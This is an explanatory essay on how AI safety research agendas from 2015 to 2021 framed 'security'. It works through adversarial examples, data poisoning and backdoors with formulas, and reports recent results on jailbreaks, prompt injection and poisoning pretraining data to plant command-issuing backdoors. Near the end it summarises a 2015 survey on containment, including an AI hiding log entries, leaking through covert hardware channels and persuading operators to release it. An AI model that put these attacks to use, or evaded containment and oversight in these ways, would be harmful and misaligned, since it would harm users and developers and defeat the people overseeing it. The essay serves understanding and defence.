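# What "security" meant in technical AI safety agendas, 2016 to 2021

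## Models, weights and what an attacker can reach

Technical AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm, and their research agendas list the problems the field should work on and why. In some of the most widely read agendas from 2016 to 2021, "security" mostly means defending a model against people who feed it crafted inputs or tamper with its training data. These agendas contain very little about someone copying the model off a company's computers or breaking into the laboratory that built it.

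Ordinary computer security covers all of these. An agenda might cover only some of them, and the reasons are easier to see once you know what a model physically is, where it is located and who can access which parts of it. This section uses an office door as its example.

### How photographs become a model

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company that replaces its staff badges with a camera by the door and a program that recognises faces, and notes that the Chinese internet company Baidu already had such a system.

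Instead of writing rules for telling faces apart, the company collects photographs, labels each with a name and runs a training program on them. The program puts a photograph through a long chain of arithmetic, compares the resulting name with the right one, and adjusts the numbers in the arithmetic slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with one photograph after another, many thousands of times. The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and the fixed layout of the arithmetic is its architecture. Chen and colleagues write a model as f_θ, where f is the architecture and θ the weights, and its answer to a photograph x as y = f_θ(x). California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the largest AI models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs.

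One of the simplest kinds of model, logistic regression, has a single weight for each input number. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, give its formula:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of input numbers, w is the list of weights and β is a learned constant. For example, a simplified door lock might recognise one employee from two measurements of a face. If a visitor's measurements are 0.8 and 0.3, the weights are 4 and −2, and the constant is −1, the sum is 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 − 1 = 1.6. The formula then returns 0.83, so the visitor is probably the employee. If the two weights are swapped, the same code returns 0.20 for the same face, and the door stays locked. The three learned numbers make this generic code recognise one particular woman. Anyone who has the weights, the constant and the code to run them therefore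 has the model.

Real recognisers stack many layers of such sums. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues built one for ten people, using a method that an office could also use. They started with a 39-layer network that other researchers had trained on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. They kept the first 37 layers unchanged and trained new final layers on top, with about 40 photographs per person. On photographs held back from training, the network identified the right person 97.43% of the time.

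Once the model is in use, it receives the camera's image as numbers, and its last layer returns a probability for each enrolled name. The door opens if the highest probability is above a threshold. Each image submitted this way is a query, and processing it does not change the weights.

### Assets, adversaries and threat models

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies established terms from computer security to AI. An asset is something of value, such as the weights, the training data, the computers or the job that the model does. A glossary from ASPR, the US government's health-emergency agency, also counts people among an organisation's assets. An adversary is anyone who sets out to harm or misuse an asset, whether a criminal gang, a state or a malicious employee. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit.

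*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the defender's three classic aims for those assets, with examples from machine learning.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at restricted information, such as the staff photographs. Locking up the photographs may not be enough to protect them, because *The Secret Revealer* presents a method for reconstructing face images from a face-recognition model and some generic public information. Integrity means that the system does its intended job without unauthorised manipulation. Sharif and colleagues violated the integrity of a face-recognition system with printed eyeglass frames, which let one male subject pass as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. Qi and colleagues mention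 "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible, which at the office would leave staff waiting outside.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classes these attacks under "privacy", where the rest of computer security would say "confidentiality". It explains that researchers who study attacks on machine learning have come to use "privacy" for leaks of a model's weights or architecture as well as leaks of training data.

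No defender can prepare for every attacker, so security work starts from a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want and what they can reach. NIST's glossary describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. Two papers on fooling face recognisers use threat models so different that each excludes the other paper's attack. For their main experiments, Sharif and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights and can change only her own appearance. They explicitly rule out tampering with the training data. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model or its training photographs but can add a few pictures to the training data.

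The eyeglasses experiment assumes that the wearer already knows the model's weights, and how she got them doesn't affect the result. This is a sensible assumption for a paper about this attack, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one. But under this assumption, a researcher can study the attack for years without asking how anyone would get the weights.

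### Five points of attack

An attacker could target any of five things at the company's office. The last row of the table includes build tools, the software the company's engineers use to assemble and install the system.

| What the attacker reaches | What the attack achieves | Aim it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image | The attacker passes as an employee by means of an adversarial example, an input designed to make a trained model err | Integrity |
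| The training photographs | Data poisoning: the next model misbehaves, perhaps through a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger of the attacker's choice sets off | Integrity, sometimes availability |
| The query interface | Model extraction: the attacker builds a copy of the model from its answers to many queries | Confidentiality |
| The server holding the weights | Weight theft: the attacker walks off with the model itself | Confidentiality |
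| The staff and build tools | Lab compromise: the attacker gets an insider's access, and through it a way to the data, the code and the weights | Any of the three |

The rows overlap. Chen and colleagues point out that a single compromised member of the data-collection team could plant the pictures their attack needs, in which case the poisoning would begin with a small lab compromise. For the simplest version of the attack, five pictures in a training set of about 600,000 were enough. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point about model extraction, since a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can work out in private what will get past the original.

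An intruder may also get in without attacking the model. Kaminsky (2024), writing for the security company Kaspersky in *Hidden dangers of biometric authentication devices*, describes 24 vulnerabilities that the company found in ZKTeco door terminals, which can recognise faces. Showing the terminal a QR code containing a simple database command was enough to open the door. The password for managing the device over the network was a whole number from 0 to 999999, set to 0 by default. Attackers could add strangers to the list of users, delete real employees and download photographs. The QR code would have opened the door even if the face recogniser had perfect adversarial robustness, meaning that it gave the right answer whatever inputs an attacker chose.

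The office door example is misleading in one respect, because a thief who wanted a face recogniser could cheaply train one. The largest language models cost far more to train. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is hard to keep secret, because an engineer can memorise it and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

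The word "security" covers two kinds of protection, so separate names are useful. Security against manipulation means stopping attackers from changing what a model does through its inputs or training data. Security of weights and laboratories means stopping them from taking a model or getting into the place where it is made. Model extraction fits neither name well, because the attacker gets a copy of the model without breaking in anywhere.

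Specialists divide the work along roughly the same line. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have: control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use and the source code, plus the ability to query the model. They explicitly leave attacks on the platform that hosts the model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. So when a document about machine learning leaves out server security, theft may have been considered another team's job rather than unimportant. The omission does little harm as long as that team knows about it.

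### The agendas

A research agenda contains few results and nobody has to follow it, but it can still matter a good deal in a young field. A doctoral student needs a problem that is small enough to start on and that other people already accept as worth solving, and a short list from well-known researchers supplies such problems. The student can still choose a problem that isn't on the list, but then has to make the case for it alone.

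Funders also set boundaries, which determine what work is eligible for their money. Qi and colleagues compare two American programmes. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* excludes "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception*, run by the defence research agency DARPA, funds defences against adversarial attacks. A proposal for a new defence against adversarial examples would be out of scope for the first programme but could be submitted to the second. A proposal to protect weights from theft would have had trouble qualifying for either, because theft involves an adversary but does not deceive the model. Lin and colleagues argue on similar grounds that clearer terms would help funders decide what to fund.

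An agenda that lists a popular problem may be recording existing interest, so none of this proves that researchers follow agendas. Sharif and colleagues recall that the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks surprised the research community. That was before the first of the safety agendas came out.

These are the documents in question, one of them slightly earlier than the rest:

- *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (January 2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute circulated with an open letter.
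- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.
- *AI Safety Gridworlds* (November 2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, a set of small test environments more than an agenda proper.
- *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence* (September 2018), by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team.
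- *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (September 2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, of Berkeley, Google and OpenAI.

Qi and colleagues describe a change over these years from *Concrete Problems*, which concentrates on accidents and acknowledges security as a closely related field, to *Unsolved Problems*, which treats many security problems as part of safety. That description doesn't specify which security problems were included. Reading the texts can settle which of the five attacks on the office door they call security. It is harder to establish whether that choice of word led researchers in the field to overlook the other attacks, and the answer depends partly on what else the authors knew and wrote at the time.

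## How adversarial examples and data poisoning work

When the safety agendas discuss security, they mostly cover two of the five attacks on the office door: adversarial examples and data poisoning. In both, the attacker manipulates data and doesn't need to break into a computer. Small models can show how each attack works, and their arithmetic also helps explain why defences have such a poor record.

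### Small changes that flip an answer

Spammers were disguising words to get past filters for years before researchers tried anything similar on neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the name "adversarial examples". They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

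minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving the problem exactly is hard for a neural network, so the paper approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. The routine found a nearly invisible change for every image tested. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image in one set as an ostrich.

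Random changes to an image do far less damage than crafted ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. The crafted images also fooled networks they were not made for, so an attacker can develop them on their own network. Images made to fool a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did.

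In the same year Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. They turned the problem round. Instead of asking for the smallest change that works, they fixed a limit on the change and asked for the most damage within it:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious file, g is the detector's score (positive means malicious), and d measures how far the new file x is from x₀. The attacker goes as far as the limit allows because a defender could catch a file that scores just below the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly. The limit represents the attacker's effort, and there may be other restrictions. In a PDF, for instance, an attacker can add content but can't feasibly remove any.

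Biggio and colleagues considered two attackers. One knows everything about the trained detector, and the other knows only which features it uses and what type of model it is. The second attacker collects similar files, labels them by querying the real detector if possible, trains a substitute detector on them, and attacks the substitute. They concluded that attackers can easily evade such detectors.

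### The fast gradient sign method

Neither paper gave a satisfying reason why such tiny changes work. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are too linear, which lets small effects add up. Many researchers had suspected the networks' nonlinearity instead.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum w·x like the one in the simplified door lock. If the attacker adds a change η to the input, the new score is

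w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker can change each input number by at most ε. The term w·η is the sum w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + …, so the attacker can choose the change to each input separately. To lower the score, they subtract ε from each input with a positive weight and add ε to each input with a negative weight. In symbols, η = −ε · sign(w), where sign replaces each weight by +1 or −1. The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is εmn for n inputs with an average weight size of m.

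Suppose a classifier has 100 weights, each +1 or −1, and gives an input a score of 5. A positive score means "employee" and a negative one means "stranger". An attacker moves each of the input's 100 values by only 0.1, down if its weight is +1 and up if it is −1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1, so together they lower it by 10, to −5, and the answer changes to "stranger".

If the attacker had instead chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The score would typically have moved by about 1, and the answer would have flipped less than once in a million tries. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Attacks also have a larger effect on bigger inputs, because the attacker can change more pixels, each up to the same limit.

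A neural network has many layers of weights, so there is no single list of signs to push against. But if the attacker changes an image only slightly, the network's error changes roughly as a linear function would. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, for a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. It can play the part that the weights played above:

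x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. The sign in front of ε is now a plus because the attacker wants to raise the loss. The attacker computes almost the same gradient as in ordinary training, but adjusts the image and leaves the weights fixed. The attack therefore takes very little computation, but running it directly on a network requires that network's weights.

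Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on logistic regression, where it is exact. The model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% on the altered digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both tests let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered this much because the images are almost pure black and white. The paper also shows a successful attack using a photograph with a limit of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

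In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step in the starting direction may miss better attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the single-step method was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible attack. An iterative version takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within ε. It finds adversarial examples that the single step misses, which makes it important for testing defences.

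### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

An obvious defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers to them. Written as a formula, adversarial training is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + η, y) over all η with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change for the current weights, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights for which even the worst change does little harm. For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer, since the best attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example with 100 weights, that is 10 points, so only inputs that score above 10 are safe. Training has to find weights for which correct answers score higher than the amount the attack can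 subtract.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers substitute an actual attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method. They averaged the losses on the clean and attacked images, and generated new attacked images as the network's weights changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it made a mistake. To check that the crafted changes were responsible for the improvement, they also trained networks on random changes of the same size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits.

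Researchers usually score defences against adversarial examples by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right under every change the attacker is allowed to make. The score applies only to the threat model used in the test, so robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel doesn't cover changes of 0.2, or an attacker wearing printed eyeglass frames.

Testing every permitted change is usually impossible, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. If a model classifies 95 of 100 clean photographs correctly and a quick attack fools it on 20 of those 95, its measured robust accuracy is 75%. If a slower attack fools it on 60 of them, the score drops to 35%, although the model is the same. The measured score is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes it too high. The digit network's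 robust accuracy of 82.1% was measured against only one quick attack.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers in the following decade regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, using variations on simple, well-known attacks. The paper recommends testing defences as cryptographers do, by assuming that the attacker knows the defence, designs the attack around it and has plenty of computing power. Most robustness scores published in those years are best treated as a record of past tests rather than as reliable measures of robustness.

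### Data poisoning

An attacker who poisons data can't set the model's weights, but can choose some of the examples that will determine them. That gives the attack two levels. Let D be the clean training data, P the planted examples and V the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail:

choose P to maximise the loss on V of the model with weights θ*,
where θ* are the weights that minimise the training loss on D and P together

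The lower line is ordinary training, which the victim carries out in good faith. The upper line is the attacker's search for planted examples that will make training go wrong in a way that serves the attacker. This is harder than making an adversarial example because the weights are no longer fixed. In principle, the attacker has to work out what model each candidate set of planted examples would produce. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the first ten years of this research, expresses attacks on inputs and attacks on training data as versions of one optimisation problem.

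Suppose a mail filter reduces each message to one number and assigns it to the class with the nearer average. Legitimate mail averages 0 and spam averages 10, so the boundary is 5 and the filter blocks a message at 6. An attacker then poisons the training data so that 5 of the 100 examples of legitimate mail are messages at 100. If the other 95 still average 0, the average for legitimate mail rises to 5 × 100 / 100 = 5. The boundary moves to 7.5, halfway between 5 and 10, and the filter accepts the message at 6 as legitimate.

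Training here just means calculating an average, and the attacker chooses where to put the planted points. Planting k points at value v moves the boundary to 5 + kv/200, so a message at 6 gets through if kv is more than 200. Five points just above 40 would be enough, as would a single point just above 200. An average offers no real protection, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it anywhere. If the filter used the median instead, the five planted points would hardly move it. The filter could also throw out extreme values, and the attacker would then have to plant examples that look ordinary.

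*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack on a real spam filter, the open-source program SpamBayes, which learns how strongly each word indicates spam. The attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of common words. The filter is trained on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, and so learns to associate ordinary words with spam. When such messages made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000, the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised as legitimate fell from 97% to 47%. A user might well then switch the filter off, which would let the spammer's messages through.

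They also tested a defence in which the defender trains one filter with each new message and one without it, compares the two on a set of known messages, and rejects the new message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. This caught all the word-list messages and brought recognition of legitimate mail back to 95%, but training took about a hundred times as long.

The defence did much worse against an attacker who wanted to block one particular email, such as a competitor's offer to a customer. Without the defence, an attacker who knew all the words in that email could keep the filter from ever recognising it as legitimate. The defence raised the recognition rate to only 21%. The known messages didn't resemble the targeted email, so a test on them showed little harm. Backdoors also exploit the difference between the inputs used for testing and those the attacker targets.

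### Backdoors

Planted examples can tie a hidden behaviour to a trigger. If the classifier with 100 weights is given one more input, which is 0 in all the clean training data, the new input's weight doesn't affect any clean example, so clean data does not determine its value. The attacker uses this input as the trigger by planting examples in which it is 1 and the label is always "employee". Training can fit these examples by giving the input a large weight, such as 20. A stranger who scored −5 then scores 15 when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the input is 0, so the stranger still scores −5.

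Real triggers are patterns in an image or strings of text, and planted examples also shift the other weights a little. Still, the example shows why the usual tests don't reveal a backdoor. Test data doesn't contain the trigger, so accuracy on it looks normal. The pictures that Chen and colleagues planted worked the same way. Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples in who creates the weakness. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that training happened to leave, and the attacker has to find it. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the weakness in advance and can activate it later without any calculation.

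### A taxonomy made for filters

Barreno and colleagues sorted all these attacks with three questions. Does the attacker influence training (a "causative" attack) or only send inputs to the finished model ("exploratory")? Does the attack let hostile input through, which they call a violation of integrity, or block legitimate input, a violation of availability? And is it targeted at one input or a few, or indiscriminate? The answers can combine in eight ways. Leaving aside the third question, these are their examples for a spam filter:

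| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on training** | The spammer sends harmless messages made of the words in a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept them | The spammer sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
| **Attack on the trained model** | The spammer misspells or replaces suspicious words | The spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and the replies bury the victim's real mail |

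Most adversarial examples belong in the lower left cell. Backdoors are attacks on training that violate integrity, and *Wild Patterns* also classifies them this way.

The 2010 taxonomy did not include leaks of information as a category and mentioned them only in its closing discussion, as a subject for further research. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that paper, added privacy as a third kind of violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). They meant attacks that use a model's answers to work out confidential facts about the people in its training data.

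Poisoning can also be gradual. One attack described in the research targeted a program that learned what normal traffic looks like on a large network and raised an alarm at anything unusual. The attacker added a little extra traffic, increasing the amount by 1% to 15% each week, and the program gradually came to treat it as normal. Within a few weeks, the faster schedules left the program unable to detect a later attack, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

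Like ordinary computer security, this taxonomy starts from assets, but it treats the model as a defense rather than an asset. The model is a spam filter or an intrusion detector, and the assets are whatever it protects. "Integrity" therefore means that nothing hostile gets past the model. Copying the trained filter off the mail server would fit none of the eight classes, and it wouldn't fit the privacy class either, because the thief hasn't inferred anything from the filter's outputs. This was a sensible way to set up the problem for a filter that anyone could download for free.

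Later researchers kept much of the structure. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) compares two of their taxonomies, and both still separate attacks at training time from attacks on the finished model. The one in *Wild Patterns* again uses all three categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

### Both problems in 2025 and 2026

For language models, crafted inputs are text. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read for a user, such as a web page or an email. Nasr and colleagues treated both as adversarial examples in a new setting and tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one.

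Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of the defences had found success rates near zero. Those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. For example, two defences against prompt injection try to keep the model on the user's task by marking the trusted text or repeating it. As few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list got past them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

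Attacking text is in some ways harder than attacking images. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and small changes of wording have unpredictable effects, so Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable. They got better results from human attackers and from programs that propose a prompt, score the model's response and try again. More than 500 people took part in their attack competition and beat every defence they faced. None of the 12 defences is robust in the sense security engineers use the word, though some may still stop a casual attacker, since Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how much harder each defence makes an attack.

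Language models first learn from enormous amounts of web text, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of this text to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each planted document contained some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish, and they counted the attack as a success if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish.

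A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1%, the share used in earlier work, would have had to plant about 600 times as much. Larger models may therefore be easier to poison, because their developers collect more text from more places while the attacker needs no more documents.

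Gibberish is a fairly mild outcome, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more dangerous backdoor that makes the model produce an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used only clean data in later training, which included teaching the models to operate a computer by typing commands. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. Ordinary ability tests showed no sign of the backdoor.

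The evidence so far suggests that taking over such an agent with 250 documents would be much harder than making a model produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using the less effective trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends on how complicated the planted behaviour is. But the models in these experiments are small, and the attack got stronger with model size across the whole range that Hu and colleagues were able to test.

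Poison without a trigger simply makes a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning reduces a model's accuracy in predicting clean text. The relative damage roughly follows a power law, C·ε^a, where ε now stands for the poisoned share of the data. They prove that smooth models of training would generally give a = 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents in their experiments were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training length. Their explanation is that models learn much of what they know from rare examples, so training can't ignore unusual data without losing something useful. This can produce exponents below 2, which means small amounts of poison do more harm than the smooth theory predicts.

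All of this assumes that the planted text reaches the training data. Developers filter what they collect from the web, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Hu et al., 2026) criticises earlier work for leaving out the filters and for concentrating on a few sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern collection. The paper examines whether text that outsiders insert into other people's web pages can survive collection, extraction and filtering, and finds that it can.

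*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines public tools built by opponents of AI, including Poison Fountain, which supplies poisoned text for the programs that gather training data. People in the online discussions it analyses disagree about whether the tools work. In 11 threads they maintain that the text will get past developers' filters, and in 16 they expect the filters to remove it.

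## What security covered in the 2015 research priorities and in Concrete Problems

The 2015 research priorities, the first of the agendas, came out in January of that year. Their passages on security cover bugs in ordinary software, attacks between states and companies, and ways to contain a dangerous AI system. They do not mention adversarial examples or poisoned spam filters, although researchers had been publishing on the former for more than a year and on the latter for much longer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which followed in June 2016, cites six papers on security, all about misleading a model through the data it receives. Neither document mentions theft of an AI system.

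### Manipulation by unauthorised parties

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the 2015 agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Dewey studied machine superintelligence at Oxford, and Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. More than 8,000 people have signed the open letter that the institute published with the agenda. The signatories recommend research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and hold that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

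The agenda ranges from unemployment to the law on self-driving cars. In the part on computer science, Russell and colleagues divide the ways in which a system might fail to do what people want into four areas of research:

- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't behave badly anyway ("Did I build the right system?")
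- Security: preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties"
- Control: keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

A verification proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. It does not show that φ is true in the real world or that ψ is the right thing to require, and validity deals with both questions. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up. The designer should have required a clean floor. This failure needs no attacker, whereas security deals with people who make a system fail on purpose.

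The definition of security fits attacks that manipulate the office door's system better than attacks that only copy it. A visitor in printed eyeglass frames manipulates the system, and so does someone who plants pictures in its training data. A thief who copies the weights from the server, or a customer who builds a copy from the model's answers, changes nothing in the system, and the door still recognises the right people. An intruder in the company's network manipulates the system only if they then alter something there. The wording is close to Qi and colleagues' description of integrity, and it leaves out confidentiality.

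But the three short paragraphs under the security heading cover more than this one-line definition. Russell and colleagues first say that AI systems in critical roles will give attackers more targets, and that attackers will probably use AI themselves. They then discuss flaws in the software that AI systems run on, citing two bugs from 2014.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with the adjacent contents of its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The "Bash" bug let attackers run their own commands on a server by hiding them in data it passed to Bash, a standard program for entering commands.

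Heartbleed doesn't fit well with a definition based on manipulation, because an attacker who uses it only reads data. A similar bug could in principle leak pieces of a model's weights, and the remedy that Russell and colleagues discuss would help in that case too. DARPA's SAFE programme was developing hardware and software that check operations against rules, using extra information attached to the data. Engineers could use this to provide memory safety, which stops a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't access, and fault isolation, which keeps a failure in one part of a system from spreading. Russell and colleagues expect such systems to prevent many flaws like Heartbleed, but not every flaw, because a proof about software is only as strong as its assumptions. The agenda therefore recommends work that would make weights harder to steal, although it never lists weights among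 the things that need protection.

The rest of the passage is mostly about AI as a tool for defenders. Machine learning could help to detect intruders, analyse malicious software and find exploitable errors in other programs. Russell and colleagues also think it "not implausible" that cyberattacks between states and private actors will be one way AI systems cause harm in the near future. The passage refers only to "harmful events" and doesn't mention theft, although states and companies often break into each other's computers to steal things. It then turns to how networked AI systems should decide which other systems to trust.

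The agenda's other sections don't cover what this definition leaves out. Under privacy, Russell and colleagues ask how risks to personal data will interact with cybersecurity and cyberwarfare. Under autonomous weapons, they ask whether oppressors or terrorists will come to prefer such weapons, but not how either group would get them. The version dated 23 January 2015 has the same definition, and the same passage on security under short-term priorities, as the article published in *AI Magazine* later that year, so the journal didn't cut a broader definition.

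A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015), offers suggestions to potential applicants for the institute's grants. It repeats the definition and the short-term passage, but its table of contents also glosses security with the question "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" In the priorities, security is the only one of the four areas without such a question. The gloss is considerably broader than the definition, since preventing unauthorised access would keep out a thief as well as a saboteur. The body of the survey doesn't build on the difference, and the two phrases were probably meant to be interchangeable.

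### The AI system as the attacker

In the long-term half of the priorities, Russell and colleagues are unsure whether progress in AI will make security easier or harder. Future systems will be more complex, and AI may make cyberattacks very effective. But defenders will have AI too, and low-level software may become much more reliable. They say considerations from cryptography seem to favour the defenders.

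*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* expects very capable systems to create a new problem, because computer security would have to guard against attacks by the system itself as well as by outsiders. If researchers haven't solved validity and control by then, it may be useful to run such a system in a "container" that limits its effects on the outside world.

The survey has several pages of questions about containment. Some concern software, such as whether to build the container into an operating system or a virtual machine, and how few channels in and out it should have. An AI system might, for example, hide entries in its own log files by inserting control characters that disrupt the program displaying them. Other questions concern hardware, because a computer with no network connection might still send signals through radio waves, vibrations or small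 changes in its power use. An alarm, or "tripwire", could go off if the system used memory or bandwidth in unexpected ways.

The staff might also be a weak point, since a persuasive system could talk someone into letting it out. The survey's suggestions include psychological screening, recording operators' keystrokes, staging false alarms to see how people decide under pressure, and login software that requires two people. The survey also recommends studying how governments prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

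Many of these measures would also hinder a human thief. An alarm for unusual traffic can go off whether the model or an employee is sending the weights out, and a two-person rule is a common protection against dishonest insiders. The survey discusses the risk that a contained system might copy itself or manipulate its operators, but it considers a model getting out only through the model's own actions. It doesn't consider that a rival company might pay an operator for a copy.

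Two other questions in the survey come close to the subject of theft. One, in the part on forecasting, is how well large innovative projects, such as the Manhattan Project, can keep secrets. The survey raises it to help judge whether large AI projects might exist without anyone having heard of them. It doesn't go on to discuss stolen AI, although Soviet spies obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project. The other question, in the part on policy, is whether AI development should involve security clearances and classified information. The survey lists clearances among many possible policies and doesn't specify which secrets they would protect.

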